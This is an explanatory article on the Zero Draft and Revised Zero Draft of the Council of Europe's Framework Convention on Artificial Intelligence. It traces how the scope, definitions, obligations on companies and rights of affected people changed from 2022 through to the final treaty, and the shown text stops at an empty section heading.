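# The Zero Draft and Revised Zero Draft of the Council of Europe's AI Convention

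## Where the two drafts came from and what kind of texts they were

The Zero Draft and the Revised Zero Draft are the two earliest texts of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). The Zero Draft is dated 30 June 2022 and the Revised Zero Draft 6 January 2023. Both came from the chair of a negotiating committee at the Council of Europe, and governments then spent more than a year reworking them.

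The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, has 46 member states. All 27 European Union (EU) states belong to it, but it is not part of the EU. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and it has also produced treaties on cybercrime and data protection that countries outside Europe have joined. The AI treaty also involved countries outside Europe. According to the Council of Europe, the 46 members drafted it with the EU, observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and several other countries, including Australia, Israel and Uruguay.

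### The choice of a framework convention

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, where member governments make the Council of Europe's decisions, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI argued for a new binding instrument rather than a non-binding one or an update of existing treaties, as Hoxtell (2025) recounts in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, in a history of the negotiations that draws on interviews.

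A binding treaty could be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. An ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and can give rights directly to people and companies. A framework convention lays down broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. The study gave three reasons in favor of a framework convention: detailed obligations for AI might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and more states would be willing to bind themselves to broad principles.

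A public consultation between March and May 2021 drew 260 responses. Hoxtell reports broad support for a binding treaty, but respondents disagreed about whether it should regulate private companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be. CAHAI set out possible elements of the treaty in its final report in December 2021, and its mandate then ended. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022 and held its first plenary meeting that April.

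The treaty's form was not formally settled when drafting began. Both drafts have "Framework" in square brackets in their titles, the usual sign in treaty drafting that wording is still open. The preamble of each nevertheless refers to the treaty's "framework character" and to further instruments that would cover specific sectors. Some of the content fitted that description poorly. For example, both drafts include a right to human review of certain decisions, which is closer to what an ordinary convention would contain.

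### From the chair's proposal to the final treaty

A zero draft is a text that the chair of a negotiation proposes so that delegations have something to amend. It is not binding, and no government needs to have agreed to any of it. The cover of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is marked "Proposal by the Chair". The draft is dated 30 June 2022, the day the Committee of Ministers instructed the CAI to proceed speedily with a binding instrument.

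The revised draft had the same status. According to the disclaimer on the cover of the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Chair prepared the text with the Secretariat's support as a basis for drafting, and it does not reflect the final outcome of the negotiations. Neither draft, on its own, shows that governments had agreed to a clause. A clause in the Zero Draft is evidence of what the Chair thought worth proposing after CAHAI's work, so its later removal does not mean that governments had accepted it and then backed out. The drafts still have some legal use, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows readers to consult a treaty's preparatory work as a supplementary means of interpretation.

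Between the two drafts, states, Council of Europe committees, companies and civil society groups sent in written comments by early September 2022, and the CAI discussed the Zero Draft at its second meeting, on 21–23 September. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended as a private-sector representative, gave its members a short account of the meeting. *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (ICC, 2022) put the deadline for the draft treaty at November 2023.

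The CAI missed that date by about four months. It used the Revised Zero Draft of January 2023 as the basis for the first reading, which produced the Consolidated Working Draft of 7 July 2023. Another draft followed on 18 December 2023, before the final reading. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

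As of early December 2026, the final treaty is not in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including 15 Council of Europe member states, five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Only the EU has ratified the treaty. EU governments approved ratification in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), dated 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

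The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. A three-month waiting period follows the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest. Both drafts set a higher threshold of six ratifications, including four from member states.

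### How the texts became public

The Zero Draft is marked "Restricted" and its cover is dated 30 June. It cannot have been published on that date, which some later accounts give as the publication date, because nearly three months later the ICC was still telling its members that the contents "may be released to the public in due course".

The text became public in January 2023, when the civil liberties group Statewatch posted it on its website. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page also included a draft methodology for risk assessment and the compilation of written comments from September. The comments are more unusual, because the CAI did not publish the positions of individual states. In their comments, the Swiss authorities asked for the draft to be made public.

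The Revised Zero Draft has no such marking and was officially released within weeks, in February 2023. The Dutch government also put a copy online, on a Rijksoverheid page titled *Revised zero draft (framework) convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The page calls the document simply the "nulversie", or zero version, of the treaty. This makes the two texts easy to confuse, and "the zero draft" in commentary from 2023 onwards can mean either one.

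### The closed drafting group

By the time the Zero Draft appeared online, civil society organisations could no longer take part in the drafting. Accredited observers could still attend the CAI's plenary meetings, but a smaller drafting group of states now shaped the wording. Statewatch, citing the news site Euractiv, attributed this to a request from the United States, which wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv also reported that the committee had not formally decided on the American proposal, although the Secretariat recorded a decision in the minutes. Its anonymous sources said that the United States had pressured the Secretariat, which had a diplomatic interest in an American signature.

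The exclusion is well established, but the evidence that the idea came from the United States is thinner, resting on one outlet's reporting. Hoxtell confirms that only states sat in the drafting group and that its documents were classified, but says the United States agreed to limit the role of outsiders and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, made a similar compromise. Officials said they wanted to work quickly and to have franker discussions after positions had leaked. The Council of Europe also had a long history of confidentiality. In the 1960s it rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of its conventions.

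Outside organisations kept some influence. The Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as "actively involved" in the treaty's development. They could attend plenary meetings and comment on the drafts that the CAI circulated. According to Hoxtell, however, the timetable left them little time to comment, the classification of documents kept them from consulting their own members, and campaigners often had to repeat written comments aloud in plenary to make sure delegations noted them. Government officials maintained that these comments did change some of the language, especially in the Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the final treaty.

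The private sector had less reason to complain, because its representatives concluded early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for companies. Their attendance fell considerably after the Consolidated Working Draft came out in July 2023.

### The European Union's mandate

A second delay had to do with the EU's own legislation. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, a regulation covering both public and private use of AI, in April 2021, and it was still passing through the EU's institutions when the Zero Draft circulated. On 18 August 2022 the Commission asked the EU governments for authority to negotiate the treaty on the Union's behalf. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) gives the legal reason: the planned treaty overlapped "to a large extent" with the AI Act and might affect EU rules or alter their scope.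 (The Council of the EU, where ministers of the EU states meet, is a different body from the Council of Europe.)

The Commission delayed the negotiations while it waited for its mandate. Statewatch cites a Euractiv report that the Commission wrote to EU countries in August 2022, telling them not to engage further in the negotiations. Those countries are 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members. Hoxtell, relying on interviews, likewise finds that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they received their mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. Much of the delay therefore fell between the two drafts, and the Chair wrote the revision before the EU had properly started to bargain.

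The governments first had to settle a disagreement over national security. In October 2022 the Czech Presidency of the Council of the EU presented them with two versions of the mandate. Option A reserved national security to the individual states but did not require the treaty to match the AI Act's scope. Under Option B, the EU would have pressed for the treaty to match that scope and therefore exclude national security, contrary to the Zero Draft. Hoxtell reports that the Commission ultimately received no mandate to include national security. Both versions also directed the EU to seek an inclusive process with meaningful participation for civil society, but the drafting group closed its meetings a few months later.

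### How the two texts were laid out

The Zero Draft has five chapters, 28 articles and an appendix. The Revised Zero Draft has eight chapters and 38 articles but is two pages shorter. The table compares their structures by subject.

| Subject | Zero Draft | Revised Zero Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, definitions, scope | Chapter I, Articles 1–4 | Chapter I, Articles 1–4 |
| Use by public authorities | Article 6, within Chapter II | Chapter II, Articles 5–7 |
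| Use in goods, facilities and services | No separate chapter | Chapter III, Articles 8–11 |
| General principles | Article 5, within Chapter II | Chapter IV, Articles 12–18 |
| Safeguards and redress | Articles 7–10, within Chapter II | Chapter V, Articles 19–23 |
| Risk and impact assessment | Chapter III, Articles 11–15, and appendix | Chapter VI, Articles 24–26 |
| Follow-up and cooperation | Chapter IV, Articles 16–18 | Chapter VII, Articles 27–29 |
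| Final provisions | Chapter V, Articles 19–28 | Chapter VIII, Articles 30–38 |

Most of the ten extra articles in the Revised Zero Draft come from splitting up old ones. Eight of the ten paragraphs in Article 5 of the Zero Draft became the seven articles of the new Chapter IV. Article 15 of the Zero Draft listed measures for AI systems posing "significant levels of risk", including protecting both people's ability to reach informed decisions without manipulation and their fair access to public debate. The Revised Zero Draft made these two measures duties under Articles 9 and 10, which apply whether or not a system is found to pose significant risk.

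The appendix was the least finished part of the Zero Draft. Article 11 required each Party (a state or the EU, once bound by the treaty) to adopt a risk assessment method that followed the model in the appendix, but the appendix contained only a title and the words "Under development". Governments were therefore commenting on a duty whose main content was not yet in the treaty text, although a separate draft of the methodology was circulating. The Revised Zero Draft replaced the appendix with national guidance and dropped the article on amending the appendix.

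Both drafts assign duties and protections by means of three defined roles:

- An **AI provider** is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system in order to put it into service.
- An **AI user** is a person or body that uses an AI system in its own name or under its authority, such as an employer that screens job applications with one.
- An **AI subject** is a person or body whose rights the use of an AI system affects, such as an applicant whom the employer's system rejects.

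The word "user" can mislead, because the drafts call the people affected by a system its "subjects". But neither draft makes an exception for private use, so someone who consults a chatbot at home would also fit the definition of a user. A company could be a subject, since that definition includes legal persons.

The revision changed two of the three definitions. In the Zero Draft, a provider could also be a body that had a system developed for it, so a ministry that ordered software from a contractor would have qualified. The Revised Zero Draft limited the term to developers, and the treaty would cover the ministry as a user once it used the software. The Zero Draft defined a subject as someone affected by decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed. The revision widened this to any effect of a system's application, with decisions as one example. It also narrowed the definition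 by replacing "legal rights or interests" in general with human rights or connected legal rights that domestic or international law already guaranteed.

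## Which systems and which actors the drafts covered

The roles of provider, user and subject apply only where there is an AI system, so the treaty's reach depended first on what counted as an AI system. It then depended on Article 4, the scope clause, which determined whose systems the treaty covered and for which purposes.

### The definition of an AI system

Article 2(a) of both drafts defines an AI system. In the Council of Europe's Zero Draft, it is a machine-based system that can inform or autonomously generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It uses data and inputs supplied by machines or people, and it influences the environment it interacts with. This is close to the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019.

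The wording was broad enough that a spreadsheet forecasting next year's sales might have met it. Commenters disagreed about whether that was a fault. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Microsoft asked for a clearer focus on machine learning and other AI techniques, so that the treaty would not cover conventional software. The civil society organisation ALLAI welcomed the breadth, saying that a definition based on a system's characteristics would stay current longer than one based on particular techniques.

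For the Council of Europe's Revised Zero Draft, the Chair replaced the earlier definition of an AI system. The new definition covered algorithmic systems that used methods derived from statistics or other mathematical techniques to carry out functions associated with human intelligence, and that assisted or replaced the judgment of human decision-makers in doing so. Its examples of such functions included classification, translation and the generation of text, sound and images.

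The new wording listed image generation but may have left some image generators outside the definition. A program that illustrates a children's book, for example, does not obviously assist or replace a decision-maker's judgment. The draft also referred to AI systems "as defined herein and in the domestic law of each Party", which suggests that national law could affect the meaning. If so, the treaty might have covered the same product in one country but not in another.

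In April 2023, Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that attended the CAI as an observer, objected in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* that the definitions of AI system, AI provider and AI user diverged from those in the proposed AI Act and from others such as the OECD's. CAHAI had recommended keeping the treaty's definitions compatible with other instruments as far as possible. The complaint is fair, but it fits the Revised Zero Draft better than the Zero Draft, because the Chair had started near the OECD's wording and then moved away from it. Like the proposed AI Act, the Zero Draft also treated an organisation that had a system developed for it as a provider, but the revision dropped this.

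In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Chair proposed new wording that covered algorithmic systems that generate content or that assist or replace human decision-making. This would have included the children's book program. The draft also dropped the definitions of provider, user and subject, and later versions did not restore them.

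By December 2023 the CAI had copied, almost word for word, the definition of an AI system that the OECD had revised the month before, and the final treaty kept it. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. The word "infers" appears to exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

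### Article 4 in the two drafts

Article 4(1) of the Zero Draft required Parties to apply the treaty to the design, development and use of AI at every stage of a system's life, whether "public or private actors" were responsible. The draft set no risk threshold for this scope, so the treaty would have applied to a chess program as well as to a system for assessing asylum claims, although some of its heavier duties concerned only riskier systems. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad". ALLAI welcomed the scope and noted that the draft had fewer exceptions than the proposed AI Act.

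The Revised Zero Draft kept the words about public and private actors, now in Article 4(2). But Article 4(1) limited the treaty to AI systems used in contexts that raise issues of human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Three other provisions described these contexts:

- **Article 5(a)** concerned AI that substantially informs decisions by a public authority, or by a private body acting on its behalf.
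- **Article 7** concerned the integrity of democratic institutions, the rule of law and the administration of justice.
- **Article 8(a)** concerned AI used to provide goods, facilities and services in essential areas, such as health, housing, education, employment and finance.

Most companies that did not work for a government would have come under the treaty through Article 8(a), which added few new requirements. Each Party had to ensure that AI in the areas it covered was compatible with domestic and international law, but only "insofar as these require relevant public and private actors to respect human rights". For example, if a country already banned landlords from discriminating, the state had to make sure that a landlord's AI tool complied. Article 8(a) did not require states to fill gaps in the law. Other articles required more, including one under which states had to ensure that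 providers and users took measures to reduce risk.

### Whether the drafts regulated companies

The Zero Draft covered both the public and private sectors, though some rules applied only to public authorities. Article 6 set requirements for them on top of the general rules for everyone, and two of the three bans in Article 14 applied only to them. The third, on certain kinds of social scoring, was not limited to public authorities. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe monitoring body, also read the draft as covering both sectors. In its September 2022 comments, it welcomed the overall scope but regretted that the stricter rules applied only to the public sector.

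Both drafts placed duties on governments rather than directly on companies, even in the provisions that mentioned "public or private actors" or providers and users. Article 12 of the Zero Draft, for instance, required Parties to "provide for the imposition on artificial intelligence providers and users of an obligation" to reduce risk, so a company would have owed that obligation under national law. Article 14 came closest to a direct rule, since it listed practices that "shall be banned" without specifying who should ban them. But Article 1(2) made each Party responsible for giving effect to the treaty in its own legislation.

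Every version of the treaty places its obligations on states, but the versions differ in whether states must impose duties on companies. The Zero Draft required this in general and the Revised Zero Draft in a narrower set of contexts, while the final treaty gives states a choice.

### From the July 2023 draft to the final treaty

The July 2023 draft dropped the phrase about public and private actors. Its new Article 4 covered AI systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever developed or used them. The article made no exception for companies, so the deletion did not in itself exclude them. Nor does the deletion show that governments had agreed to the change, because the article was the Chair's proposal and the Council of Europe's committee had not yet discussed it.

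The Zero Draft expressly applied some of its principles to research. The July draft introduced an exception for research and development, unless people tested or used the systems in ways that could interfere with human rights. The final treaty has a similar exception. According to Hoxtell, campaigners wanted obligations to apply from the earliest stages of development. Officials feared that this would stifle innovation and argued that the treaty should focus on the use of AI, where the risks to human rights materialise.

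The disagreement over companies became visible in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, which contained three options for the scope clause:

- **Option A** kept the July approach and made no distinction between public and private.
- **Option B** applied the treaty to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf. For other private entities, each Party had only to take "appropriate steps".
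- **Option C** covered everyone in principle but moved the distinction into separate clauses on implementation. Parties would take steps to "address progressively risks and impacts" from private entities.

Article 3(1) of the final treaty has the structure of Option B and some of the language of Option C. Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), each Party must address the risks and impacts of AI activities by other private actors and submit a declaration explaining how. The Party can either apply the treaty's main principles and obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to those private actors or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Explanatory Report, these measures need not include new legislation and can be administrative or voluntary.

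### The opt-in dispute

This compromise came out of one of the most contentious disputes in the negotiations. Hoxtell describes two competing models. The treaty's obligations would cover companies either unless a state exempted itself (opt-out) or only if a state chose to apply them (opt-in).

EU officials backed the opt-out model. They argued that AI poses risks to human rights whether a public body or a company uses it, and the model matched the AI Act, which regulates both. The United States backed the opt-in model, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The US government could accept binding rules for its agencies and their contractors because the executive branch already had legal authority over both. The executive branch had no comparable authority over other companies, and Congress was still debating what to do about AI. The opt-in model also had a political advantage,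 since it let the United States sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in model prevailed is true of the obligations in Chapters II to VI. But a state that does not apply them to companies must still address the risks in some other way and explain its approach in a declaration, a requirement that the Commission secured. This duty is of doubtful value, since a government could point to a voluntary code of conduct.

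Ævarsdóttir's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presented the objections of the legal affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly, a Council of Europe body of national parliamentarians. The committee regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and called the difference "a significant loophole". It argued that the choice of measures makes states' obligations hard to predict. It also cited European Court of Human Rights case law that already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors. The committee therefore wanted all member states to declare that they would apply the treaty in full to companies. Ævarsdóttir added that the drafting group had settled the scope too late for the plenary to analyse it meaningfully.

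Supporters of the compromise argued that a less demanding treaty would attract more countries. Hoxtell calls this a trade-off between depth (how precise and prescriptive the treaty is) and breadth (how many states are likely to join). The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, considered breadth more important. Giving up depth would make little difference within the EU, because the AI Act would bind companies there anyway, but people in countries without such a law had more to lose.

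The effort to attract more countries has so far brought signatures but few binding commitments. None of the four countries behind the opt-in model has ratified, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. If the United States never ratifies, the other Parties will have accepted a weaker treaty without gaining the country that pressed hardest for the concession.

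### Reservations

The first two drafts would have made exemptions of this kind much harder, because Article 26 of the Zero Draft and Article 36 of the Revised Zero Draft banned all reservations. A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or modify the effect of one of its provisions. Without that option, a government that did not want to impose duties on companies had to get the scope clause changed or stay out of the treaty.

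GPD welcomed the ban on reservations but warned that it might be dropped during the negotiations. If governments insisted on reservations, GPD wanted the treaty to allow them only for a limited number of specified provisions. By July 2023 the ban was in square brackets, with a footnote postponing the decision, and the December draft added a placeholder for a "federal clause".

Article 34 of the final treaty allows only one reservation, which lets federal states take on obligations in line with the division of powers between their central and regional governments. This limit is almost as strict as the original ban on reservations, but it matters less than it would have in 2022, because Article 3(1)(b) already gives states much of the flexibility over companies that they might have sought through a reservation.

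### An employer under the three texts

Suppose that a private company uses AI software to rank job applicants and rejects someone with a low score.

Under the Zero Draft, the software would have counted as an AI system because it generates recommendations, and Article 4 would have covered the company even though it was private. The state would have had to give the applicant a right to human review if the decision affected their rights or interests. If the software posed a significant risk, the state would also have had to make the company reduce that risk and keep records.

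Under the Revised Zero Draft, the software would still have qualified, but it is less clear whether the company would have been covered. Article 8(a) names employment as an essential area, but it concerns the "provision of goods, facilities and services", and a company filling its own vacancies is not obviously providing a service. A recruitment agency would have been covered more clearly. If the article applied, the state would have had to ensure that the company complied with existing law, such as a ban on racial discrimination in hiring. Where the decision affected human rights, the applicant would also have had a right to human review.

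Under the final treaty, the applicant's protection depends on the country. If the state applies Chapters II to VI to private actors, the applicant should benefit from the treaty's provisions on remedies and safeguards. If it has chosen other measures, the applicant may have only the protections those measures offer, perhaps a voluntary code for recruiters. But if the same company screened applicants for a ministry under contract, it would be acting on behalf of a public authority, and the state would have to apply the treaty to it.

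### National defence and national security

Both drafts excluded outright only AI systems used "for purposes related to national defense". They did not exclude systems used for national security. The defence exclusion reflected the Council of Europe's Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope.

In the September 2022 comments, Japan questioned whether the exclusion could work at the design and development stage, because AI generally has both military and civilian uses. Developers of an image-recognition model, for example, may not know whether it will be used in a drone or a hospital scanner. Japan also asked how "national defense" differed from the broader term "national security".

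The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, wanted the exclusion deleted. It pointed out that military technology is often put to civilian use later. It also argued that the Council of Europe's lack of competence over defence does not exempt defence from human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights has rules on when states may depart from some of its obligations in wartime, which shows that it still applies then.

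The July 2023 draft had no general exclusion for defence. It allowed exceptions to the treaty's principles on grounds that included defence and national security, but only where a Party's national law and international obligations already permitted such exceptions. By December, the draft again had a separate defence exclusion, along with four proposals on national security.

Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security so that governments that disrespect human rights could not join while exempting their security activities. The EU wanted to exclude national security, in line with the AI Act and with its member states' authority over their own security. The United States eventually gave way.

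Under Article 3(2) of the final treaty, a Party does not have to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts this qualification as a victory for campaigners, but three of the four proposals in the Council of Europe's December draft were stricter. They allowed the exemption only "if" the activities complied with international law, so a state that broke the law could have lost the exemption. They also limited it to "essential" security interests, a word the final text omits.

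The Parliamentary Assembly's committee tried to restore the condition. Ævarsdóttir reported that the committee also proposed deleting Article 3(4), which excludes national defence, and allowing exceptions for defence on the same terms as for national security. Governments adopted the treaty in May 2024 without either change.

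## Rights, remedies and limits on public authorities

Within their scope, the drafts protected people from harmful government use of AI by setting conditions that public authorities had to meet when using a system and by giving the people affected procedural rights. Most of the conditions had been removed by July 2023, while some of the rights lasted longer.

### Checks on public authorities

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Zero Draft set extra rules for the public sector. Under Article 6(2), an AI system needed an appropriate legal basis, and states had to ensure that the necessity and proportionality of its use were carefully considered beforehand. Article 6(4) required training for the systems' operators, including on the systems' limitations.

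Human rights law applies a similar test when a state interferes with a right such as privacy. The interference must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A city that wanted to analyse camera footage with AI, for example, would have needed a law that allowed it and a reason why a less intrusive method would not work.

Article 6(2) had no risk threshold. In the Council of Europe's compilation of comments, Microsoft objected that it seemed to cover "mundane software functionalities" in email services and spreadsheets. Microsoft accepted stricter rules for high-risk public uses but argued that proportionality tests are normally for cases where rights conflict. It asked the CAI to reserve them for systems that inform actions or decisions affecting human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Japan listed Article 6(2) among the provisions it found too ambitious.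 The Council of Europe's committee on democracy and governance, by contrast, suggested extending Article 6 to design and procurement.

Microsoft's reading was fair, since the Zero Draft defined AI broadly enough to include a ministry's spam filter. But the draft required the check to take account of context, so a check on a spam filter could have been very short.

The Council of Europe's Revised Zero Draft came close to what Microsoft had requested, although no published record explains the change. Article 5 applied only where AI was "substantially informing decision-making". Such use had to be compatible with the state's human rights obligations, and any resulting interference with rights had to be lawful and necessary in a democratic society. Article 5 kept the familiar tests of lawfulness and necessity but did not require an authority to apply them before using a system.

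An advance check remained only in Article 7, where it applied to using AI to draft or revise laws and policies on the roles of the executive, the judiciary and other democratic institutions. Few agencies would ever consider this use. The check became stricter, because a competent national authority had to assess necessity, proportionality and risks both before and during the use. A ministry that used AI to redraft the rules on judicial appointments might have needed such an assessment, but the article would not have required one for a police force buying crime-prediction software.

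### The threshold argument

One argument in the legal scholarship is that this revision changed the treaty's starting point. On this view, the Zero Draft assumed that public use of AI inherently interferes with human rights, so it required a legal basis and a proportionality check for every use. The Revised Zero Draft dropped that premise and introduced thresholds for causation and severity. For causation, the system had to inform a decision and the interference had to result from its use. For severity, the system had to inform the decision "substantially".

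The causation threshold is clear from the text and could have mattered in practice. If a city scanned faces in a public square and stored the results without making decisions about anyone, Article 6(2) of the Zero Draft would have applied. Article 5 of the Revised Zero Draft arguably would not have, even though the scanning could intrude on privacy.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Article 6 of the Zero Draft opened with the "increased risks" of AI in the public sector, so the Chair may have intended the check as a precaution, without assuming that every use interferes with rights. "Substantially" measures how much a system contributes to a decision, and a system can contribute a great deal to a trivial decision, so the word is better understood as part of the causation test than as a test of severity. The Zero Draft had already used the same threshold to define an AI subject and to trigger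 human review, and the revision extended it to the duties of public authorities.

The Council of Europe's Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023 dropped the special rules for public authorities, and the final treaty, which opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), did not restore them. Article 4 of the treaty requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes this as a duty to take stock of existing laws and ensure that they remain effective as AI develops, so a state that considers its laws adequate need not add to them.

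The old test appears in the Explanatory Report's commentary on the national security exemption, which states that exempt activities that interfere with human rights must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate.

### The rights of AI subjects

Article 7 of the Zero Draft gave practical effect to the definition of an AI subject by giving people affected by AI-informed decisions a claim to notice, human review and, where appropriate, records and explanations. The right to know that one is dealing with a machine belonged to "any person", so it also protected people who were not the subject of a decision.

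The table follows these protections into the final treaty.

| Protection | Zero Draft | Revised Zero Draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of a system's use | Where appropriate, with access governed by national law | Required for relevant use, with no right of access | Required if the system could significantly affect human rights |
| Notice that AI informed a decision | Required | Where appropriate | Where appropriate and applicable |
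| Explanation in plain language | Where appropriate | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Enough information to challenge a decision | Where appropriate | Required as part of any notice | Required for systems that could significantly affect human rights |
| Human review | A right | A right, for decisions affecting human rights | Not in the text |
| Knowing that one is dealing with AI | A right | A right | States must "seek to ensure" notification |
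| Option of dealing with a human | Where appropriate | Where appropriate | Not in the text |
| Access for people with disabilities | No specific rule | Effective access to the safeguards | States must take account of specific needs |

The biggest loss in the revision was the separate duty to explain. Article 7(3) of the Zero Draft required providers or users, where appropriate, to offer "explanations and justifications" in plain language. Article 19(b) of the Revised Zero Draft required only enough information to contest a decision or the use of the system. The two duties overlap, but information that is enough to contest a decision may not justify it. For example, someone who learns that a missed payment lowered their score can contest the decision without being told why a missed payment should count.

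The revision also narrowed the right to human review. The Zero Draft covered decisions affecting human rights, other legal rights and interests, so it might have applied to the refusal of a parking permit. Article 20(1) of the Revised Zero Draft mentioned only human rights and fundamental freedoms.

Other changes strengthened the text. States' duty to set up a system for recording relevant uses of AI no longer carried the qualification "where appropriate". People could now contest the use of a system as well as the decision it produced. This partly met the Istanbul Bar Association's proposal for a right to object, as in data protection law. Article 20(3) required that people with disabilities have effective access to the safeguards. A blind person, for example, might need the information in a format that a screen reader can handle.

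The drafts only partly support the link some scholars draw between the removal of the term "AI subject" in July 2023 and the later loss of concrete rights. The July draft dropped the right to human review, but it kept the right to know that one is interacting with AI and the option of interacting with a human instead. The December 2023 draft removed that option and replaced the right to know with a duty to notify. Provisions about "any person" did not depend on the definition of "AI subject", and the July draft used "affected person" where it needed a substitute.

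### When states could restrict the rights

Article 8 of the Zero Draft allowed states to restrict these rights by law where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The permitted grounds included national security, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of crime and the protection of morals. They match the grounds on which the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to interfere with private life.

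In the Council of Europe's compilation, ALLAI warned that such broad grounds risked "completely undermining" the rights in Article 7. It wanted states to be allowed to hide AI use only in a few carefully selected situations, after a formal process and for a limited time. The Istanbul Bar Association noted that the draft Explanatory Report referred to a very limited number of cases, while the wording of Article 8 allowed many more.

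The International Commission of Jurists also objected that Article 8 said restrictions "may" be imposed by law where necessary, which did not clearly forbid restrictions that failed this test. It also argued that grounds for restriction designed for the right to private life were unsuitable here, because Article 7 also affected the rights to an effective remedy and of access to a court. The European Convention does not let states restrict those two rights in the same way.

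Article 21 of the Revised Zero Draft met the first objection by making the test mandatory, since restrictions "may only" be provided for by law where necessary and proportionate. But it replaced the list of grounds with "a legitimate public interest", so a government no longer had to tie a restriction to a listed aim such as public safety. It might have argued that saving staff time was enough, although it would still have had to show that the restriction was proportionate.

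The revision arguably strengthened the second objection. In the Zero Draft, the duty to provide redress was in Article 5(5), which the restriction clause did not cover. The Revised Zero Draft moved redress to Article 19, and Article 21 allowed restrictions on the rights in Article 19. A state could therefore have claimed a power to restrict access to redress as well as to information.

The final treaty has no restriction clause for these provisions. According to the Explanatory Report, states can still make exceptions to the information duties for public order, security and other important public interests, as provided for by human rights treaties. This wording is vaguer than Article 8 of the Zero Draft, but it ties the exceptions to existing human rights law.

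### Redress, remedies and the preamble

The jurists also criticised the Zero Draft's use of "redress". International law gives people a right to an effective remedy, which includes both redress and access to an independent and impartial procedure, if necessary a court. Article 5(5) also concerned only "unlawful harm", but an act can be lawful under national law and still violate human rights. If a statute authorised a discriminatory scoring system, for example, an official could argue that the harm was lawful.

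The revision addressed little of this criticism. Article 19 called for "effective redress mechanisms" but kept both "redress" and "unlawful harm". The July 2023 draft finally referred to "effective remedies for violations of human rights", and the adopted treaty kept this wording, adding "accessible".

The jurists also proposed deleting "where appropriate" from the first and third paragraphs of Article 7, arguing that it gave states and companies more discretion than privacy law allows. They wanted a firmer requirement that states provide the option of dealing with a human wherever procedural fairness and human rights required it. The revision removed "where appropriate" from the duty to record but kept it in the provisions on telling people about the use of AI and on the human alternative.

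Article 7(5) of the Zero Draft left the exercise of the rights to domestic law, which the jurists called misleading because the rights come from international law. The Revised Zero Draft deleted the paragraph but added "in accordance with its domestic law" to the provisions on redress, human review and the right to know.

The Zero Draft's preamble also drew objections for referring to a "proper balance" between respect for human rights and "various economic, security and other interests" in AI. Sweden asked for clarification and suggested that human rights should come first in a treaty of this kind. The jurists objected that the wording presented rights and security as opposing goals, and wanted the paragraph deleted or rewritten.

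The Revised Zero Draft partly accommodated them. It referred to ensuring respect for human rights while "taking into due account" the same interests, so rights were no longer merely one side of a balance. The July 2023 draft removed the reference to those interests, and the final preamble does not contain it. But the Explanatory Report still leaves states to decide how to balance competing interests when they tailor their measures to the level of risk.

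### Articles 14 and 15 of the final treaty

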